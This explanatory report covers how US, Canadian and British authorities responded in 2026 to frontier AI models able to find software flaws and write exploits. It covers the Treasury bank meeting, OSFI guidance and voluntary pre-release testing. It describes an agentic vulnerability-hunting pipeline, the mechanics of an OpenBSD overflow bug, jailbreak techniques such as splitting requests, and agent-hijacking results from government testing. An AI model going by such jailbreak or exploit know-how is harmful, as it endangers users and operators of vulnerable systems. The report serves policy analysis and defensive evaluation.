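# How governments respond to AI models with advanced hacking ability: meetings, briefings, disclosure requirements and access terms

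## The models, the companies that hold them and the agencies that respond

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The company did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme that its *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the same day. Governments had a stake because the software runs banks, hospitals, power grids and their own offices, but they could not examine the model unless Anthropic agreed or the law compelled it to.

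Other companies' frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) have since matched or passed it. Official responses range from a meeting with bank executives in April to export controls on two later Anthropic models in June, and include briefings, voluntary testing and disclosure laws. The reach of each response depends on how the models work, who holds them, and which agencies can order a developer to act.

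### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A language model produces text, but developers now run these models as agents. A surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, so the model can open files, run software and try again after a failure.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to look for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet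 may get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on its own file, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might break and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it gave up or wrote a bug report with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. A final copy read the report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

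One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges the ranges of bytes that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. The byte numbers are 32 bits long, and the code compared two of them, a and b, by checking whether a − b was negative. This works while the numbers are within 2^31 of each other. If an attacker places the start of the range about 2^31 away, the subtraction overflows and the start passes both tests, for being below the gap and for being above everything acknowledged so far. OpenBSD then deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic could not know beforehand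 which run would succeed, and the thousand runs on OpenBSD together cost just under $20,000.

Controlling a machine is much harder than crashing it. Carlini and colleagues also report a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, that lets an attacker write a few stray bytes into memory. They doubt anyone could easily turn it into an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker gets from a crash to control by building "primitives", small, reliable abilities such as reading off-limits memory, and chaining them until the target runs the attacker's code.

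Mythos Preview improved most on its predecessors at exploiting software flaws. On ExploitBench, an academic test with 41 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, it reached the highest level, running arbitrary code, on 21. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the same tooling. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 repaired flaws, it succeeded by the intended route on 157 tasks within two hours, against 15 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Some standard defences were switched off for these ExploitGym results. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. The academics who built ExploitBench then checked the results and transcripts.

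### One skill, two uses, and the filters between them

Security specialists call such an ability dual-use because it is useful for both defence and attack. Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and often must exploit it to learn how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. This suggests that a developer cannot easily leave the skill out of a model that is good at programming.

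Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers worried people at first but became standard defensive tools. The comparison is limited because Mythos Preview can produce a finished exploit, while a fuzzer only produces a crash. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may gain in the short term. Repair is slow, and when they wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A published patch can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed.

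Developers try to separate the two uses with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, separate programs that monitor traffic and block dangerous output. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse more readily when an account is flagged as high-risk. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI tests new models against the jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones and runs automated attacks to look for more. This testing can show that known jailbreaks fail, but others may still work.

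The filters also have difficulty judging intent, because a request to find a vulnerability in a server reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the blocking for security professionals who qualify.

### Who holds the weights

An AI model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most leading American developers do not release the weights of their strongest models. Customers send questions over the internet to the developer, or to a cloud company that hosts the model for it, and receive only the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off an account, quickly tighten a safeguard or switch the model off for everyone. A government that wants to test such a model before release needs the developer's consent or legal power over the developer. Because the developer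 has this central control, a government with legal power over it can affect every user through a single order.

None of this holds for open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it on private machines, where the publisher can't monitor or recall it, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months and that he expects some to have the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. If either estimate is about right, restrictions on a closed model do little more than allow some months to repair software.

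### What outsiders have measured

Most of Anthropic's claims in April were hard to check. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities but could describe only a handful, because publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the others, they published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents, so that readers can later confirm Anthropic already had them. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the bug reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. That is decent evidence about the sample, but the larger totals are extrapolated from it.

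The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

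With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. So does an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found that the version given to Glasswing partners was much stronger than an early one. The early version's scores were close to GPT-5.5's, which explains why some commentators who had seen only those scores thought the alarm was overdone.

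The simulation also left out many of the obstacles to attacking real networks. The model started with network access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but declined to draw conclusions about well-defended ones. The result makes Anthropic's account more believable, but it doesn't confirm the company's boldest claim, that the model can find unknown flaws in mature software, because the test network was built to be vulnerable.

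In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. A model gets this rating if it can, without human help, develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, gave a slightly less strong assessment of the model's abilities. The model scored 100% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

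On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The models started without login credentials and had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research domain. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

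AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, as well as a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and no human team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines already inside, so they did not have to break in. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for the budget and tooling, which a determined attacker could improve, but less so for the starting position. Haigh, for the NCSC, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

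Attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary so far. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But the agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the new features were speed, persistence and low cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

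### The agencies

No single federal law governs AI in the United States, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The main federal document on models with hacking ability is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets out a voluntary arrangement for developers to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

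Of the six agencies that recur in this history, only the export-control bureau can clearly bind a developer over who gets a model.

| Agency | What it does | Can it give a developer orders? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks; its director determines which models the June order covers | No general power over private developers |
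| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks | No; its binding directives reach federal civilian agencies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models for the Commerce Department by agreement with developers | No |
| US Treasury | Runs financial policy and sanctions, and works with regulators on the security of banks | Not over the release of a model |
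| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Controls exports of sensitive goods and technology | Yes, over exports: it can demand a licence, even by private letter to one company |
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and publishes findings | No |

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

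### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- April: American financial officials meet bank executives about the model.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- August: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes as still unpublished in October.
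- September: OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and begins to release it.
- 29 September: Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises.
- 4 October: President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.
- 30 November: Prime Minister Andy Burnham tells a parliamentary committee that AI tools appear to have enabled an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.
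- 1 December: UK AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest simulated network.

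## Convening and briefing, and how to tell a meeting from a rule

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of seven large American banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model. The meeting began at eight in the morning and took half an hour. People have since read obligations into it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke that week as if Anthropic had promised to hold the model back until officials were satisfied. The head of a technology vendor told banks to treat the warning as a legal trigger.

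Calling companies to a meeting does not by itself create a legal duty. But the two men who called this one had great power over banks and very little over an AI developer, so it could mean different things to the banks and the developer.

### Five questions to ask of a measure

Five questions separate a measure that binds someone from one that only informs or persuades:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do, and by when?
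3. Which law gives officials the power to demand it?
4. What happens to someone who refuses?
5. Who can review the measure and strike it down?

All five questions have firm answers for a capital requirement, the rule that makes a bank fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money. The requirement binds banks, sets a ratio and rests on banking statutes. A bank that falls short faces limits on its dividends or worse, and a court can review the requirement. None of the five questions has an answer for a minister's speech about the dangers of AI, and most of what governments did about Mythos in its first weeks was much closer to such a speech.

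The third and fourth questions need separate answers, because an official with no power to demand something from a company may still control something the company wants. A company that declines a request breaks no law, but it may lose a contract or wait longer for a licence. It would find it hard to prove that its refusal was the reason, and even harder to appeal.

Political scientists' standard vocabulary for the means a government uses comes from Christopher Hood's *The Tools of Government* (1983), which sorts them by the resource the government draws on. The four resources are information, legal authority, money, and organisation, meaning the government's own staff and equipment. Hood called the first "nodality", the advantage of sitting at the centre of a network. A government can use any of the four to find things out or to change what people do. The meeting of 7 April drew on information,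 CAISI's testing of models draws on organisation, and an export control draws on authority. Hood's categories help less when an official draws on two resources at once, as bank supervisors nearly always do. A banker who hears a warning from the Federal Reserve gets information, but also knows that the Fed's examiners will be back with legal authority.

Central bankers call this mixture moral suasion, which means persuading banks to do something that no rule requires. In a well-known case from September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gathered the big banks and brokers that had dealt with Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund. Fourteen firms put up about $3.6 billion to rescue it. Bear Stearns legally refused. The officials wanted one specific outcome, and anyone could see afterwards whether they had got it. It is harder to judge what officials wanted from the meeting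 about Mythos and whether they got it.

### Half an hour at the Treasury

The best evidence of who attended is *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026), which the Federal Reserve publishes. The entry lists Bessent and the chief executives of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, BNY, State Street and Morgan Stanley. Early press reports left out BNY and State Street. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which broke the story. With Dimon, those attending would have included the heads of all eight American banks that international regulators class as globally systemically important.

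American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* says the meeting took place at the White House and Anthropic's executives attended. The location is probably wrong, because Powell's calendar puts the meeting at the Treasury, as do Bloomberg and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The calendar also lists nobody from Anthropic, but Anthropic's absence is a little less certain than the location because a calendar entry can leave people out.

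The calendar gives no subject for the meeting. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg and Claims Journal said it was meant to make sure that banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Hassett confirmed the first part on Fox News, saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them". Nobody has published minutes, slides or a list of requests. The two officials may have asked for something specific, such as a date for repairs or a report back, but there is no public sign of it, and half an hour with seven chief executives left little time for detail.

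The word "summons" in Bloomberg's headline makes the meeting sound more dramatic than it was. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group of the largest lenders. A source told American Banker that the extra meeting was added to their schedules at the last minute but that "there was no rush to Washington". The short notice and the pairing of hosts were unusual, however. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Their interpretation is reasonable, because the Federal Reserve had no part in the quarrel.

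Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that threats to the payment system helped prompt Bessent's concern about AI, and that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Securities, told American Banker that one bank's trouble could spread because customers who cannot reach their money, or who stop believing it is safe, may lose confidence in banks generally. He did not think such a crisis was imminent.

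### What the meeting required of the banks, and of Anthropic

The meeting did not oblige the banks to do anything. No one has reported that officials set a task or deadline, and they did not need a statute to invite bankers to the Treasury. Dimon did not attend, and no one has reported any consequence. American courts generally would not review a warning like this, because it is not a final decision that settles someone's rights or duties.

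The banks still had good reason to act on what they heard, because the Federal Reserve supervises all eight of them. Bloomberg notes that regulators have in recent years made banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational mishaps, and that banks have sometimes resented this because such risks are hard to measure. Even if nobody mentions it at the meeting, a bank that ignores a warning from its supervisor may find the supervisor less willing to accept the bank's own estimate of those risks.

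Anthropic faces almost none of that pressure. It has no banking charter to lose, and neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve examines its books or can stop it from releasing a model. On the available evidence, its staff did not attend the meeting, and nobody has suggested that the officials asked anything of the company there.

On Friday 10 April, however, Hassett listed Anthropic's agreement to withhold the model from the public "until our officials have figured everything out" among the steps the government was taking. If there was such an agreement, nobody has said which officials made it, what they had to figure out or what would happen if Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic had announced three days earlier that it would withhold the model, citing the danger of misuse. Hassett may have been claiming some credit for that decision. He may also have known of a private understanding,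 since the two sides had been talking before the launch. He pointed to no law that would let a regulator enforce any such agreement.

The idea of a legal trigger comes from TJ Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies and spoke to American Banker. He argued that when the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair call bank chiefs to an unscheduled briefing, they are documenting that "You were told". He said a bank that knew of the danger and has no record of acting on it is in the worst possible position under the regulators' cybersecurity guidelines, the disclosure rules for listed companies, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires financial firms to protect customer data.

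Marlin is right that a bank that suffers a breach will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But every duty on his list existed before 7 April, and the meeting added none. His argument also depends on a record of what the banks heard, and the only official record is a calendar entry with no subject. As a vendor, he also has a commercial interest in raising alarm.

A week later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent its clients a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which identifies no new legal duty. It recommends faster patching, checks on software suppliers, tighter control over access to systems, and better detection of intruders. The firm concedes that "none of these recommended measures is new". Law firms earn money by explaining new duties to clients, so the fact that the memo doesn't mention one is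 decent evidence that none existed.

### What Anthropic told the government

Officials could warn the banks on launch day because they already knew about the model. Anthropic has said publicly that it discussed Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. A source cited in Claims Journal said the company briefed senior officials and important companies on its own initiative before the release. Fox News reported a similar account from a source close to Anthropic, who did not name the agencies.

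The government had started at least one conversation itself. About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited a CNBC story. It is unclear whether Mythos came up on the call. In Hood's terms, the government was using its central position to gather information, and a week later it used that position to get banks to act.

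A developer's briefing scores even lower on the five questions than the Treasury meeting does. No federal law required Anthropic to brief anyone, and the company chose which officials to brief, when to do it, and what to tell them. If it had left something out, the officials could not have penalized it and might have had no way to notice. Unlike an order, though, a briefing can alert officials to an unreleased model that they may not otherwise know to ask about.

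This arrangement looks fragile because Anthropic was briefing one part of the government while fighting another in court. Fox News recounts that the company held a $200 million Pentagon contract until February, when the two fell out over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. Anthropic went to court, and an appeals court declined to suspend the label in the same week as the Treasury meeting.

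Anthropic may have kept talking to officials because it took the danger seriously, because it wanted to repair the relationship, or both. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 April that the White House chief of staff was going to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By July, the conflict had eased following the limited release of Mythos, according to Reuters' *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*. A company that expects some goodwill in return has a reason to brief officials, but that reason weakens if the dispute resumes or the news is bad for the company. In June, Executive Order 14409 created a standing arrangement for early contact between developers and security agencies but left it voluntary.

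### From warning to guidance in Canada

The Canadian response went further in writing than the American one, and it shows where a warning starts to become something examiners can use. On Friday 10 April, three days after the Treasury meeting, the Bank of Canada, the finance ministry and bank executives met to discuss cybersecurity. Claims Journal reported that a ministry spokesperson confirmed Anthropic's model was among the topics. This was the same kind of meeting as the one in Washington, except that the ministry itself acknowledged the subject at once.

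On 29 April, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed the written warning to chief technology, security and risk officers across the industry. It therefore went to many more firms than Bessent and Powell had met with, and to the people who would have to act on it. Reuters revealed the email, with some passages blacked out, in July after an access-to-information request. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin on its website dated April 2026, covers the same subject in very similar words.

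How much the bulletin asks of a bank depends on the verbs. OSFI introduces each list of security measures with the phrase "institutions can consider", which leaves the choice to the bank. The measures include:

- installing suppliers' patches faster and more often;
- keeping an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations;
- dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot easily reach the rest;
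- testing defences against AI-assisted attacks.

Elsewhere OSFI writes that institutions "should" evaluate whether their main controls still work well enough and fast enough. On governance it writes "we expect" and refers to principles in two of its earlier guidelines, B-13 on technology and cyber risk and E-21 on operational resilience.

The bulletin gets its force from those references. Supervisory guidance goes beyond a warning by describing how the supervisor expects a well-run bank to deal with the danger, and examiners then compare each bank with that description. A Canadian bank that keeps to a fixed monthly patching cycle breaks no rule in the April bulletin. But B-13 already calls for timely identification and repair of weaknesses, and an examiner can now ask how a monthly cycle meets that standard when a model can write a working exploit within hours. If the answer is poor, the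 examiner can record a finding and press for a plan to fix it. In the extreme case, the superintendent can issue a formal direction under the Bank Act, which a court can enforce. Mondaq's legal article *Managing The AI Risks In The Financial Sector* advises that OSFI's existing requirements already apply to AI systems and that banks should review them with AI in mind.

American supervisors work in a similar way, but with a clearer legal limit. Under a rule that the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators adopted in 2021, guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not penalise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still cite guidance as an example of sound practice when they fault a bank under the laws against unsafe banking. The Treasury meeting produced no public text for examiners to work from, so it did not amount even to guidance.

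OSFI published its second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 13 July, the Monday after Reuters sent the regulator questions about the April email. The bulletin covers banks' own use of AI. OSFI suggests, for instance, that every AI agent have its own identity and only the access it needs, and that high-impact actions wait for approval.

OSFI also suggests that banks require suppliers, in their contracts, to disclose whether and how they use AI to deliver services. This lets a bank regulator influence technology companies it cannot give orders to, but only if those companies want to sell to banks and the banks have enough bargaining power to get the clause.

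In October OSFI returned to the subject in the half-yearly update of its risk outlook. The update focuses on frontier AI and calls for stronger governance, controls and testing, according to CityNews' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). By November the superintendent, Peter Routledge, was openly considering firmer measures. In *Q&A With OSFI Superintendent Peter Routledge* (2026), an interview with the law firm Torys, he said that his office had so far followed the principle "first, do no harm", on the view that banks would work out a new technology before their regulator did. He said that this mindset "is now running into reality" and that OSFI had to start asking whether the industry needs minimum safety standards for AI.

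Routledge's reason is probably the best argument for moving from warnings to rules. Some banks do more in response to a warning than others. He argued that once customers suspect some banks are better protected, they move their money to the ones that look safe, which can itself destabilise the system. A minimum standard for all banks removes that reason to move money. If he is right, a warning that only half the industry follows could leave the other half more exposed to a run than before, even if the average bank is safer.

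There is also a case for holding back from rules. According to OSFI's April bulletin, frequent patching and updating can cause outages. Each bank has to weigh the risk of leaving a known vulnerability open against the risk of breaking a payment system with a rushed patch, and the right balance differs between a modern app and a decades-old ledger. A warning lets the bank decide. A rule with a fixed deadline would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide who gets them. Minimum standards that require a result, such as being able to restore payments within a certain time, would avoid some of these problems, though Routledge did not say what form his would take.

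### Britain, and regulators further from the developer

British officials had less influence over Anthropic than American ones did, because the company is foreign and outside their field. Their first steps look much like the others. The Bank of England planned to ask the heads of large banks and insurers how they were preparing, according to a Telegraph report cited by Bloomberg. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us" during the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in Washington. The model dominated the discussions there, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

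Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, through which the main financial regulators coordinate, and he wanted those regulators to assess the threat quickly. The board can recommend standards to its members but cannot impose them, so a warning from its chair does not bind British banks, just as Powell's did not bind American banks. Such a warning can still prompt regulators in many countries to start work at the same time, and each regulator can use its powers over its own country's banks.

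The table applies the five questions to the American and Canadian measures.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What they must do | Legal power | After a refusal | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury meeting, 7 April | Nobody | Nothing specific that anyone has reported | None needed | No formal penalty; a bank may face harder questions later | No court; legislators and reporters can ask |
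| Anthropic's briefings | Nobody | Nothing; the company chooses what to tell | None | Nothing | Nobody outside the room |
| OSFI's April bulletin | Nobody directly | Consider a list of measures | Supervisory role; refers to existing guidelines | Examiners may ask why | Anyone can read and criticise the text |
| Guideline B-13, as examiners apply it | In practice, banks and insurers under OSFI | Find and repair weaknesses in good time | Canadian financial-institution law stands behind it | Findings, closer supervision, in the end a formal direction | Courts, once OSFI issues a direction |

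None of the four binds Anthropic. Even B-13, which has real force, works entirely on the companies that an attacker might target.

### What a meeting achieves

The clearest advantage of a meeting over a rule is speed. Bessent and Powell met the bankers on the day of the launch. Canadian officials held their meeting three days later, and OSFI took 22 days to issue a written warning. Seven months after the launch, Routledge was still asking whether to have minimum standards at all. If Anthropic staff were right in May that similar models would be widely available within six to twelve months, a regulator that waited for a rule would have used up much of the time banks had to prepare.

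Officials can also use a meeting to show chief executives what to prioritize. A large bank's security staff could read Anthropic's announcement, but the chief executive controls the budget. When the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair spend half an hour on a software problem, the chief executive hears directly from them that it matters. Competing banks hear the same message at the same time, and officials can learn from the banks.

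Acting that quickly meant relying heavily on the developer's account. On 7 April almost everything the public knew about Mythos came from the company that built it, and Powell was passing on a warning about a model that the Federal Reserve could not use itself. Fortune noted that some experts suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto adviser and an influential critic of Anthropic, asked on his podcast whether the alarm was a tactic, but concluded that people should "take this seriously".

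Sacks had no wish to flatter Anthropic, which makes his judgement more credible, but he gave no sign of having tested the model. OSFI was slower but had better evidence. Its April bulletin links to the British AI Security Institute's evaluation, which supported Anthropic's main claim for weakly defended networks. The earlier warning was still defensible, because the obvious responses, patching faster and watching for intruders, would have been sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

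A more serious weakness is that the Treasury meeting left out regional banks, insurers, stock exchanges and payment processors, as well as hospitals and power companies. An attacker will look for whoever is least prepared. Later that morning Powell spoke for 15 minutes with the head of PNC, a large regional bank, and two days later he had a long meeting with an advisory council of community lenders. The Federal Reserve's calendar lists no subject for either conversation, so it is unclear whether the smaller banks heard the same warning. JPMorgan, the one invited bank that missed the meeting, was a named partner in Project Glasswing and so could try the model for itself.

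The meeting left almost no written record. Reporters disagreed within days about where it took place and who was there. Nobody can now check whether the officials described the danger accurately, or whether a bank did what they asked. The Canadian email was also private, but it was in writing, so Reuters could request it, quote it and put questions to the regulator.

There is little evidence that any of this changed what banks do. Bruce Ross, chief technology officer of Royal Bank of Canada, told Reuters in June that the industry was dealing with the threat by "building our own AI defenses" and would continue to do so. This is one executive's account, without figures. He was responding to Mythos itself and did not credit a regulator's warning. In May, an interviewer asked Dimon and Amodei whether the alarm over Mythos was justified, and neither answered directly, according to Fortune (2026).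 Dimon said that cyber had been his bank's biggest risk "for years", which suggests that the largest banks already knew it mattered before any meeting.

A convincing test would compare how long banks took to install critical patches, or how much they spent finding flaws in their own software, before and after April. Examiners can see both, but bank supervisors keep their findings on individual banks confidential.

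## Testing before release by agreement

Officials have better evidence for their warnings about a model if government staff have already tested it, ideally before the developer releases it to anyone else. No American or British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models for testing, so the two countries' testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, rely on agreements with developers.

### What the testers get, and what they can do with it

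The first American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would research together how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

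On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed under these agreements. This is probably the most valuable thing a tester can get, because a customer whose request for an exploit is refused learns only about the filter, not what the model could do for an attacker who gets past it.

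Britain set up its institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July 2025. These agreements are also voluntary.

The 2024 American announcement set no rule on what the institute could publish, so past practice is the best guide. In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most of the American tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards built into the model. The institutes published this finding on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

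In 2025, CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Neither institute can delay a release. If an institute's testers find a danger, they tell the developer, which decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead. The testers can also tell other parts of the government, some of which have powers that the institute lacks.

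### How 90 days became 30

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. An executive order was then supposed to set a fixed procedure for early access. On Wednesday 20 May, leaders of five large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received invitations to watch President Trump sign it in the Oval Office the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air.

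*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, phoned the president that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and would do nothing to endanger the country's lead over China. Bessent, however, reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had asked for mandatory testing.

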